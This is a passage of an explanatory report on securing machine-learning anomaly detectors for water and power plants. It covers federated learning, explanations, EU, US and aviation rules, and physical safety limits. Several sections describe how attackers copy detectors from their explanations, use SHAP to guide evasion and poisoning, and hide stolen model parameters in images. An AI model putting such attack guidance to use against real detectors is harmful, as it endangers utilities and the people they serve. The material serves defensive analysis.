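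Explanations that show similar past cases, one of the four kinds Mink and colleagues showed to security practitioners, could leak records without any attack. If utility A's system explained an alarm by showing the most similar training example, and that example came from utility B, utility A would see data that federated training was supposed to keep at B. Each utility can avoid this by showing only its own past cases, but a small plant that joined because it had never recorded an attack would then have no past attacks to show.

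The noise that protects training records can also make explanations less reliable. The earlier detector computes its alarm score as 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.2b + 0.2ab, where a is the level and b is the flow. When both readings are 1, the score is 0.9, and the Shapley values are 0.5 for the level and 0.3 for the flow. If private training adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of the four numbers in the formula, the score has a standard deviation of 0.2 and falls below an alarm threshold of 0.5 in about 2% of training runs. The difference between the two Shapley values has a standard deviation of 0.14, so the explanation wrongly ranks the flow above the level in about 8% of runs, which is more often than the alarm fails in this example.

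In *Privacy Meets Explainability* (2022), Saifullah Saifullah and colleagues tested several privacy methods on images and time series and reported that they caused non-negligible changes in the models' explanations. An engineer who checks a model's explanations before deployment should therefore check the version trained with noise added for privacy.

### Explanations in an attacker's hands

An outsider copying a linear detector that takes 51 readings has to find 51 weights and a constant. If the detector returns only a score, this takes 52 trial inputs. If it also returns a saliency map, one input is enough, because the gradient of a linear formula is its list of weights. Smitha Milli and colleagues extended this idea to simple neural networks in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018). Their practical methods needed orders of magnitude fewer trial inputs than attacks that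 saw only predictions. An attacker with a good copy can test attacks on it without setting off any alarms.

*Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez Collado, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, is the most extensive study of this danger in electricity grids. In each attack, the intruder sends inputs to a model or studies a copy of it, calculates explanations, and uses them to decide what to change. The experiments included evading, poisoning and copying intrusion detectors, and misleading industrial cameras. The attacker learned from the explanations which few features to alter, and the thesis reports that guided attacks did more damage with fewer changes than unguided ones.

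Hiding explanations from operators would not necessarily stop such attacks. For the attacks on its network of power controllers, the thesis assumes an intruder with perfect knowledge, who could run SHAP on the model without seeing an operator's screen. An intruder who can only send trial inputs can also run SHAP, given enough of them. Withholding explanations mainly hinders attackers who have neither the model nor many attempts. Against them, a company could show explanations only to control-room staff and limit how many inputs any account can submit.

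To exploit an explanation, attackers also have to make a real change based on it, such as altering a packet's length while keeping the packet working. Sánchez Collado calls this requirement a key limiting factor, as Pierazzi and colleagues did for malware.

In one of the thesis's experiments, explanations made an attack less effective, an exception to its conclusion that they consistently help attackers. In this attack, an intruder steals a model's parameters and smuggles them out inside pictures of network traffic that security teams exchange. When the intruder hid 1,000 characters in randomly chosen pixels, a random forest still classified all the normal pictures in one data set correctly. When the intruder used SHAP to choose the pixels, hiding two characters reduced that figure to 84%. The guided method also had to store the position of every chosen pixel. For each hidden bit, this took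 four times as many bits as a whole character of text. A more efficient way of storing positions might make the method workable.

An intruder may also want to falsify the explanation without changing the alarm. Amirata Ghorbani, Abubakar Abid and James Zou showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2017) that tiny changes to a picture can keep the predicted label while giving a very different explanation. In a plant, a falsified explanation could send the operator to the wrong valve. A certified radius does not prevent this, because it guarantees only that the label stays the same.

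### A brittle feature and a moving address

The same thesis gives an example of explanation helping the defender. Sánchez Collado trained detectors on traffic from a laboratory network that uses the industrial protocol Modbus, in which each message carries the address of the device it is meant for. SHAP showed that a random forest relied on this address more than on any other feature. The addresses never changed in the laboratory, so the model had learned a shortcut that could fail if somebody rearranged the network.

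The proposed remedy is a moving-target defence, which keeps changing some part of a system so that attackers can't rely on what they have learned. A relay would give the device a new random address for each connection and translate it back before the message reached the equipment. The detector could then no longer use the address as a fixed sign of an attack.

The measured benefit is smaller than the thesis's summary suggests. The summary says that reliance on the address "collapses", but the address's average SHAP value fell only from 0.021 to 0.019, and the address remained the most important feature. The value for payload length changed more, rising from 0.002 to 0.014, which made it the second most important feature.

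| Detector | Accuracy before | Accuracy with random addresses | Accuracy with random addresses, under evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99% | 95% | 13% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Isolation forest | 87% | 47% | Not reported |
| One-class support vector machine | 48% | 26% | Not reported |

The defence nearly halved the accuracy of the last two detectors, which, like most plant detectors, learn without labelled attacks. The random forest's 95% accuracy may be no better than that of a detector that never raises an alarm, since attacks made up only about 3% of the collected data. The thesis concludes that the defence doesn't protect against carefully designed inputs and should accompany other measures. The relay would also add some delay and could become a single point of failure.

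SHAP was useful because it revealed a weakness that engineers could investigate. Removing the weakness required changing the system, and only a new attack could test whether the change was enough.

Sánchez Collado also points out that some attacks can be detected without a learned model. One common way to intercept messages on a local network is to claim the network address of a legitimate device. A simple program can raise an alarm whenever two devices claim the same address. The reason for each alarm is clear from the rule, and there is no training data for an intruder to poison.

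### How hardening can shorten an explanation

Adversarial training can make attributions easier to read. Suppose a linear classifier gives one reading a weight of 0.5 and 50 others a weight of 0.01 each. An attacker who can shift every reading by up to r can move the score by

r × (0.5 + 50 × 0.01) = r

Half of that movement comes from the 50 weak readings. Adversarial training penalises a weight for how much it helps the attacker, so a weak reading keeps its weight only if it improves predictions enough to offset the penalty. If none of the 50 does, their weights shrink to zero, and the explanation of an alarm lists one reading instead of 51.

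Prasad Chalasani and colleagues proved in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2020) that, in single-layer networks, adversarial training produces explanations that list fewer inputs and is equivalent to training for stable explanations. In tests on standard image datasets, adversarial training also shortened the explanations of deeper networks. Training for either robustness or stable explanations may therefore improve the other.

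The benefit applies mainly to classifiers, since most plant detectors have no labelled attacks to train on in this way. A shorter list may also omit something useful. If an intruder falsifies one of the 50 weak readings and the hardened model ignores that reading, the list can't include it.

### One alarm, two explanations

Participants in federated learning may receive different explanations from the same model. Shapley values measure how far each reading moved the score from its value in normal operation, and normal operation differs between plants.

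Suppose two water companies use the two-reading formula, with level and flow on a common scale from 0 to 1. Their plants, A and B, both report a level of 1 and a flow of 1, and so get the same alarm score of 0.9. At plant A, level and flow are usually 0, so the level's share of the score is 0.5 and the flow's is 0.3. Plant B usually has a full tank, with a level of 1, and a flow of 0. Because its level is at the normal value, the level's share is 0 and the flow's is 0.4.

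Both explanations are correct. An engineer at A should look at the level first, and one at B has no reason to. But if the companies investigate a coordinated attack together, they might conclude they are dealing with two different problems.

The two plants could agree on one baseline, such as the average of their normal states, with a level of 0.5 and a flow of 0. Secure aggregation could calculate this average without revealing either plant's normal state to the coordinator, although with only two plants each could work out the other's. Both plants would then get the same explanation, with a share of 0.25 for the level and 0.35 for the flow. However, plant A's explanation would now rank the flow first, and both would describe a departure from a state in which neither plant normally operates. It seems better to use local baselines for the operator on duty and a common one for joint investigations,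 and to label each screen with the baseline it uses.

Participants with personalised models no longer share the whole model, so their explanations can differ for another reason. Two plants may get different explanations for an alarm because of their baselines, their local layers or both, and the explanations alone won't show which.

### Two papers that promise to combine the methods

Papers that combine these methods for infrastructure security often list the methods' benefits without testing how the methods interact. Four researchers at American universities wrote two such papers with very similar aims.

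In *Cognitive Threat Intelligence and Explainable Federated Security Analytics for distributed Infrastructure Systems*, Rahman, Haque and colleagues (2026) combined federated learning with SHAP and LIME. They tested two methods based on decision trees (random forest and XGBoost), an autoencoder and an LSTM on two public network-traffic datasets, NSL-KDD and CIC-IDS2017. XGBoost did best, scoring a random attack above a random harmless connection about 98% of the time. They also reported that the system caught about 98% of denial-of-service attacks and 95% of network scans, and compared how much data each of four participants sent.

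In the paper's detailed count of errors, the system wrongly flagged 35 of 985 normal connections, or 3.6%. At one decision a second, that would mean about 3,070 false alarms a day, compared with 86 from the water plant's detector. The paper gives no scores for participants training alone or for pooled data, so a company can't tell how federated training affected performance. It also says that federated averaging combined the models, but doesn't explain how, given that two decision trees with different splits have no matching parameters to average.

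Rahman and colleagues conclude that SHAP and LIME improved transparency. Their evidence is a chart of the most important features, in which the amount of data a computer sent ranks first. They did not test whether the explanations were faithful to the model or whether all four participants would have received the same ones.

The other paper, *Explainable AI-Driven Cyber Risk Analytics and Model Reliability Assessment for Intelligent Governance* (Haque, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), involves no federated learning. Its methods section names four classifiers and describes three kinds of SHAP plot, but its results section shows no SHAP plots and reports the accuracy of a support vector machine, which isn't one of the four. The classifier made 11 errors in 4,500 cases, but it only had to separate harmless traffic from floods of messages meant to overwhelm a server. These floods are among the easiest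 attacks to notice, and they made up 57% of the test.

| What the paper tested | Rahman and colleagues | Haque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Federated training | Yes, with four participants | No |
| Explanations | One chart of feature importance | No results shown |
| An attacker who adapts to the defence | No | No |
| Data from separate real organisations | No | No |
| Users' trust or decisions | No | No |

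Haque and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They warn that near-perfect scores on one benchmark don't establish reliability elsewhere, and they leave tests with live traffic, drift and evasion to future work. Both papers still present their systems as a basis for trustworthy security in critical infrastructure, but their results support only the claim that the classifiers work on public recordings of ordinary office traffic.

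### Evidence about how an update came about

Ge and Koshizuka (2026), in *Extending FAIR Principles with Observability for Trustworthy Federated Learning*, argue that an operator cannot use secure or robust aggregation to determine whether a participant's training process was sound when it produced an update. This problem would remain even if a system resolved the conflict between the two methods. A utility may, by mistake, train on recordings that stopped updating weeks ago or on data with two columns swapped, and its update may still look ordinary.

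Their proposal, FAIR-O, extends an existing set of principles that data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. It adds observability, meaning that others can keep checking the conditions under which a participant trains. Each participant monitors three things:

- its computers and network, including whether they are available and overloaded
- its data, including how recent and complete they are, where they came from and whether their format has changed
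- its compliance with the agreed rules on using the data

In each training round, software at the participant's site turns these observations into a short, signed report. The raw data and detailed logs stay there. A small language model can explain the observations to local staff, but fixed rules produce the report, so an explanation the model makes up can't change it.

Such reports could help with the seawater plant that looked dishonest because its update differed from the others. Ge and Koshizuka note that a federation may mistake unusual data for malicious behaviour when it has no information about how an update was produced. A report that a plant had changed its data format would give the coordinator a reason to investigate before excluding the plant. The reports also suit secure aggregation, because the coordinator can use them without seeing any update. It could exclude a participant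 from a round, or ask it to multiply its update by a smaller weight before masking it.

Ge and Koshizuka have built only a prototype with two participants. In one experiment, both ran on the same computer with invented data sets and exchanged signed reports. One report showed that a data set on city air quality met all the original principles but lacked a way to monitor the service that supplied it.

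The other experiment trained a shared model on data from semiconductor manufacturing. Participant A had 940 records, with 4.5% of the values missing. Participant B had 313, and the researchers deliberately damaged its data by raising the share of missing values to 14.1%, reversing 16 labels and adding noise. B still contributed a quarter of every average, because it held a quarter of the records. The reports did not yet affect this weight or decide who took part, so the experiment can't show whether using them would have improved the model.

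The reports also create a privacy problem, because frequent outages or missing data could reveal to a rival or an intruder which plant is struggling. Ge and Koshizuka acknowledge that the underlying observations may be sensitive, so they share only summaries.

A signature establishes who sent a report, but not whether the report is true. In the prototype, the sender and recipient also share the secret key used for signing, so a recipient could forge a report and a third party could not tell who had signed it. More importantly, an intruder who controls a plant's training computer can sign a false report that everything is in order, just as a corrupted sensor can sign a false water level. The zero-knowledge proofs of physical relations are harder to fake, but they cover only the relations that engineers have written down. FAIR-O's reports are more likely to reveal accidental failures than deliberate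 attacks, for example when a plant has been training on last month's recordings since a disk filled up.

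## What do authorities require before such a model is used?

Authorities give infrastructure companies plenty of advice on black-box models but few binding rules. In December 2025, security agencies from seven countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology. In April 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a more detailed guide, but no draft seems to have appeared yet. The European Union's AI Act is law, but its duties for infrastructure start in December 2027 and cover fewer models than one might expect. All three call for robustness and interpretable outputs, and none requires federated learning. They also rely on the older engineering practice of restricting what a machine can do so that its mistakes cause limited harm.

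### Advice from seven countries

CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote the joint guidance with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Following it is voluntary. It has four principles:

- Understand AI, including its particular risks, and train staff to check its outputs.
- Consider whether the plant needs AI at all, because an established tool may do the job with less complexity.
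- Establish governance, which means deciding who answers for the model and testing it continuously.
- Embed oversight and failsafes, so that the plant can carry on when the model fails.

The agencies want companies to test in stages. Early tests use simplified equipment so that engineers can try many versions quickly. Later tests use realistic equipment, including real hardware, that isn't running the plant. The model moves into the plant for further testing only after these stages. The water plant could do this last stage by running the new detector beside the old one. Staged testing should reveal whether a detector is too slow or raises too many alarms, but not how many attacks it misses.

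Companies should also set thresholds at which a plant drops the AI system and returns to conventional control. A grid company can do this easily, for example by comparing its model with a crude forecast, such as last week's demand at the same hour, and switching to that forecast whenever the model has done worse over the past day. The water company can set a threshold for false alarms but not for missed attacks. It can't count those, so the detector's record will look better than usual if an intruder has found a way to keep it silent.

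The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology, because it can invent plausible falsehoods. Such AI could still advise an operator under this guidance, but a tired operator may accept bad advice without checking it.

The authorities are less sure about explanations. They list a lack of explainability as a risk because it makes errors harder to diagnose and lengthens recovery, and they encourage companies to explore readable models and explanation tools where possible. But they call it "an open question" whether such tools would be adequate for operational technology, and the attribution tests on SWaT and WADI support their doubts. They still tell operators, in the same guidance, to request clear documentation of how a system reached its outputs.

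Their advice on contracts is more immediately useful. A buyer should ask the vendor to disclose where the product uses AI and where its models are hosted, let the operator switch AI features off, and report any sign that the system can give improper advice. The buyer should also ask whether the product can work without a continuous connection to the vendor.

### A profile that NIST has yet to draft

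NIST plans a version of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework for critical infrastructure, called a profile. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) lists the sector's strict requirements as deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. It also identifies a heightened need for adversarial robustness throughout a system's life.

Deterministic behaviour means that the same input always produces the same output. A neural network with fixed parameters is usually deterministic. Language models often aren't, because engineers build randomness into their answers, as CISA and ASD's ACSC point out. Methods that certify robustness by adding random noise also produce slightly different votes each time, unless engineers fix the noise in advance. Repeatable outputs help investigators reproduce a fault, but they can still be wrong. A deterministic detector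 that misses an attack once will miss the identical attack every time, so an intruder can find an attack that works on a copy of the detector and then use it on the real one.

A system degrades gracefully if it loses performance gradually and makes the loss visible. For example, a load forecast might widen its range when a weather station fails instead of continuing to give a single number with high confidence. A fail-safe system moves to a harmless state when it can no longer work properly.

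One of Sheh and Stanley's examples is a plant-monitoring system hardened against adversarial input and monitored for changes that take it outside its "verified regions of validity". This closely matches what the water plant needs. The note gives no test for deciding when a system is hardened enough and no method for verifying such a region, as expected, since its purpose is to invite suggestions.

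NIST says in its *Concept Note* announcement that it will develop the profile with a community of operators, vendors and researchers. Its programme page, updated on 30 September 2026, shows no draft. NIST is also revising version 1.0 of the underlying framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. A separate NIST profile on AI and cyber security, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is available as a preliminary draft. The concept note does not specify how much robustness is enough for an operator such as a water company.

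### When the EU treats a model as high-risk

Most duties in the AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, includes AI used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Black-box AI used for any other purpose in a power station or waterworks is usually not on the list.

Much therefore depends on the meaning of "safety component", which the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified in July 2026. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure endangers them. Systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

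Recital 55 of the AI Act adds that components intended solely for cyber security should not count as safety components. A recital explains a law's purpose and guides its interpretation, but it isn't itself a rule. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) keep the distinction. Another law firm, Cuatrecasas, reports that under the draft, a system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity to count as a safety component, which excludes functions that only provide information.

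A load forecast is therefore probably not high-risk, and neither is an assistant that sorts security alerts. A model that stops a chlorine pump when the dose looks dangerous probably is. The water plant's anomaly detector is harder to classify. The provider's stated purpose decides the matter, so the detector appears not to be high-risk if the provider sells it only to catch intruders, but appears to be high-risk if the provider sells the same program to prevent overflows from any cause. This is odd from an engineer's point of view, because a missed false reading causes the same flood in both cases.

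One could argue that even the intrusion detector qualifies, because people are in danger if it fails while operators take the absence of alerts as a sign of safety. A vendor would cite Recital 55 in response. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), which cover the general principles, state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so the Commission can't settle the dispute by itself.

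The European Commission treats human oversight as a duty that comes with high-risk status, so vendors can't avoid that status just by requiring a person to approve each action. Human involvement affects the classification only if it helps show that the system has a minor role, such as preparing material for someone else's assessment. Splitting a dosing guard into several modules doesn't help either, because the Commission would assess them as one system if they jointly influence a decision.

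### What Articles 13 to 15 demand

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the company using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The vendor must supply instructions stating the system's tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the foreseeable conditions that could affect them. The instructions must also describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable". A vendor might therefore comply by providing a clear manual and well-documented error rates, without a feature attribution for every alarm.

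Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, but the article does not establish that warning operators about this tendency reduces it.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Vendors may use backup and fail-safe plans to achieve robustness. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against poisoned data, poisoned models, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. These requirements cover much of the research on robustness, but the article sets no numerical threshold, so having a robustness certificate, for example to a radius of 0.41, doesn't by itself determine whether a detector complies.

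The technical standards that were supposed to spell out such duties were late, which the European Parliament and Council give as one reason for postponing the rules. The Omnibus leaves the three articles unchanged, but it lets a product that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The vendor still has to demonstrate accuracy and robustness.

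For the infrastructure uses in Annex III, vendors assess their own compliance, and the Act does not require an outside body to check it. Self-assessment is cheaper and lets vendors keep their models confidential. It also lets them choose the tests they profit from passing, and published evaluations of security models show how much the choice of test can affect the results.

The Omnibus gives some buyers better access to proprietary models. If a water company turns an ordinary anomaly detector into a safety component, the company takes on the provider's duties. The original vendor must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and grant access for testing. But the vendor owes none of this if it clearly specified beforehand that nobody may convert its product into a high-risk system, and cautious vendors will presumably include that restriction as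 standard.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system's output leads to a decision that significantly affects them. The European Commission's *Article 86* page confirms that the right doesn't apply to the critical infrastructure systems listed in point 2 of Annex III. A household that loses its water because of a model's output therefore can't use this article to demand an explanation. The exclusion doesn't affect control-room staff, because Article 13 covers their need to interpret the output.

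### Dates after the Omnibus

The European Parliament and Council postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act applies to systems already in service by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A privately owned plant that installs a high-risk model in November 2027 could therefore run it for many years without meeting Articles 13 to 15. Routine retraining after a pump replacement probably isn't a significant change of design, but the article that exempts existing systems is unclear on this. A company that fears losing its exemption has a reason to leave a model unchanged even when the plant has drifted and the model needs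 updating.

### How aviation turns duties into engineering tasks

Some industries have their own rules. The Omnibus moved machinery out of the AI Act's full high-risk regime. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an unofficial commentary, explains that the Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the machinery law. Civil aviation already had separate rules.

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which would give the aviation industry detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It covers systems that assist a person (level 1) and systems that work with a person as a team (level 2). The proposal builds on guidance that EASA published in 2024, which asks a manufacturer to do four things that infrastructure companies could copy:

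1. Define the operational design domain, the exact conditions under which the model may work. For the water plant, this would include the pumps, recipes, flow rates and seasons that the training data cover.
2. Show that the data represent these conditions, and keep records that connect each requirement to a test.
3. Freeze the model before approval, so that the version in use is the version that passed.
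4. Monitor the inputs in service and detect when they leave the approved domain.

EASA defines explainability partly by the reader's needs. The information must be understandable, relevant, suitably detailed and provided at a suitable time. A pilot with ten seconds to act therefore needs a different explanation of an event than an investigator with ten weeks.

The 2024 guidance also covers cases where a black-box model can't be explained well enough. If assurance and explanation leave too much risk, the manufacturer has to add another layer of protection, such as an independent monitor that can take over. EASA therefore doesn't treat an explanation as a substitute for control over what the system does. Freezing the model means that each new version needs fresh evidence, so after installing a new pump, the water company would face the same delays that already make retraining slow.

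### Limits that hold whatever the model does

An engineer can restrict a model without understanding it. Suppose the water company lets a model open and close the inlet valve to save electricity. The tank overflows at 2,000 millimetres, the level rises by at most 0.5 millimetres a second, and the valve takes 60 seconds to close. A simple controller can override the model when the level reaches

2,000 − 0.5 × 60 = 1,970 millimetres

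The tank then can't overflow, whatever the model outputs, as long as the level sensor, the controller and the valve work. In practice the engineer would set the limit lower to allow for sensor errors. The company has to trust three simple devices and one figure for the maximum inflow, and it can test all of them.

The arrangement fails if an intruder freezes the level sensor, because the controller and the model would both see the same false reading. A mechanical float switch doesn't share this weakness. Suppose intruders try to make the tank overflow once every three years, the detector misses half of their attempts, operators stop the rest, and the float switch fails one time in 100. The expected number of overflows a year is

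1/3 × 0.5 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0017

or one in 600 years. Without the switch, it would be one in six years. Improving the detector so that it misses only 10% of attempts would give one overflow in 30 years without the switch. The switch therefore reduces the risk by a factor of 100 and the better detector by a factor of five. An engineer can also check the switch by lifting the float, which is far easier than measuring the detector's miss rate.

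The failure probabilities of the model and the safety system can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia planted malware, later named Triton, in the plant's safety controllers. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which eventually exposed the intrusion. An intruder who compromises a model may therefore also compromise a safety system on the same network.

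CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that companies send data out of the control network to the model without giving the model lasting access back into it. A model that can only read a copy of the data can't open a valve, even if an attacker takes it over. The agencies also recommend that companies limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation.

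If the worst action these limits allow is tolerable, the company has less need to trust each prediction. It doesn't have to know why the model opened the valve at 3 a.m. if the worst result is a slightly higher electricity bill. It still needs evidence that the model saves money on average, which it can get from its bills.

### Silent detectors and slow approvals

Limits on a model's actions add little protection when the model only detects attacks. When it misses one, it takes no action for a controller to block and makes no recommendation for a person to approve. The float switch helps only because somebody foresaw an overflow. An intruder who keeps the chlorine dose at the lowest permitted level for weeks, or who slowly wears out a pump, may do harm without crossing any limit. The operator then still depends on the detector having a low miss rate.

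Human approval also works only if detection, approval and action together take less time than the harm takes to occur. If the tank will overflow in ten minutes, the detector raises an alarm after ten seconds and the valve takes a minute to close, the operator has 8 minutes and 50 seconds to decide, which is enough time to read a gauge. Protective equipment typically has to disconnect a short-circuited power line within a fraction of a second, which is too fast for a person to approve. People can approve the rule for disconnecting it in advance, but then the evidence for the rule has to be good enough before the rule operates. CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

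Some systems have no convenient safe state. Stopping a dosing pump for an hour may be harmless, but disconnecting a city from the grid causes the disaster the company wants to prevent. Attackers can also trigger a failsafe deliberately. If a plant returns to manual control whenever its model receives strange inputs, an intruder who can supply them can choose when that happens, perhaps at night with one person on duty. The company should therefore rehearse manual operation regularly, which also helps staff keep their skills.

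### Does any authority ask for federated learning?

Neither the joint guidance nor NIST's concept note mentions federated learning. The AI Act comes closest in Recital 69, which concerns personal data. The measures it says providers may take include technology that brings the algorithm to the data and trains a system without the parties sending or copying raw data. This describes federated learning without naming it. The recital is more relevant to a security team's logs than to a pump's flow readings, which are seldom personal data.

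In their joint guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that collecting operational data in one place gives attackers a better target. Federated training avoids this, which is a reason to consider it. The agencies also warn that a trained model may retain process data for longer than the plant would, and federated training doesn't prevent that.

Federated learning can make the AI Act's data requirements harder to meet. Article 10 requires training data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. A provider that trains on pooled records can inspect them, but a federated coordinator never sees the records and has to rely on what each utility reports. Recital 69 expressly leaves the data requirements in force.

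### Requirements and the evidence for them

The table matches the main requirements with methods that could provide evidence. An independent limit on what the model can do reduces the evidence needed in most rows, but much less where the danger is that the model misses an attack.

| Requirement | Who asks for it | Method that could supply evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy that lasts | AI Act, Article 15; CISA and ASD's ACSC | Tests on later data; running the model beside the old system | Enough real attacks to measure a miss rate |
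| Resistance to manipulated inputs | AI Act, Article 15; Sheh and Stanley | Simulated attacks; certified robustness | Agreement on which changes an attacker could make, in bar and litres |
| Resistance to poisoned training | AI Act, Article 15 | Physical checks on the data; robust aggregation | A reliable defence against backdoors |
| Outputs that people can interpret | AI Act, Article 13; Sheh and Stanley | Readable models; attributions tested on known manipulations | Trials of operators' decisions with and without explanations |
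| Deterministic behaviour | Sheh and Stanley | Repeating identical inputs | Evidence that the repeatable answer is right |
| Effective human oversight | AI Act, Article 14; CISA and ASD's ACSC | Timed drills with planted errors | Results from working control rooms |
| Safe failure and return to conventional control | AI Act, Article 15; CISA and ASD's ACSC; Sheh and Stanley | Disconnecting sensors on a test bench; thresholds for measured errors | A warning sign for attacks that the model misses |
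| Representative training data | AI Act, Article 10 | Inspecting the records; signed reports from participants | A way to check records that nobody outside may see |
| Control over sensitive plant data | CISA and ASD's ACSC | Federated learning with secure aggregation | Tests between separate utilities with different plants |
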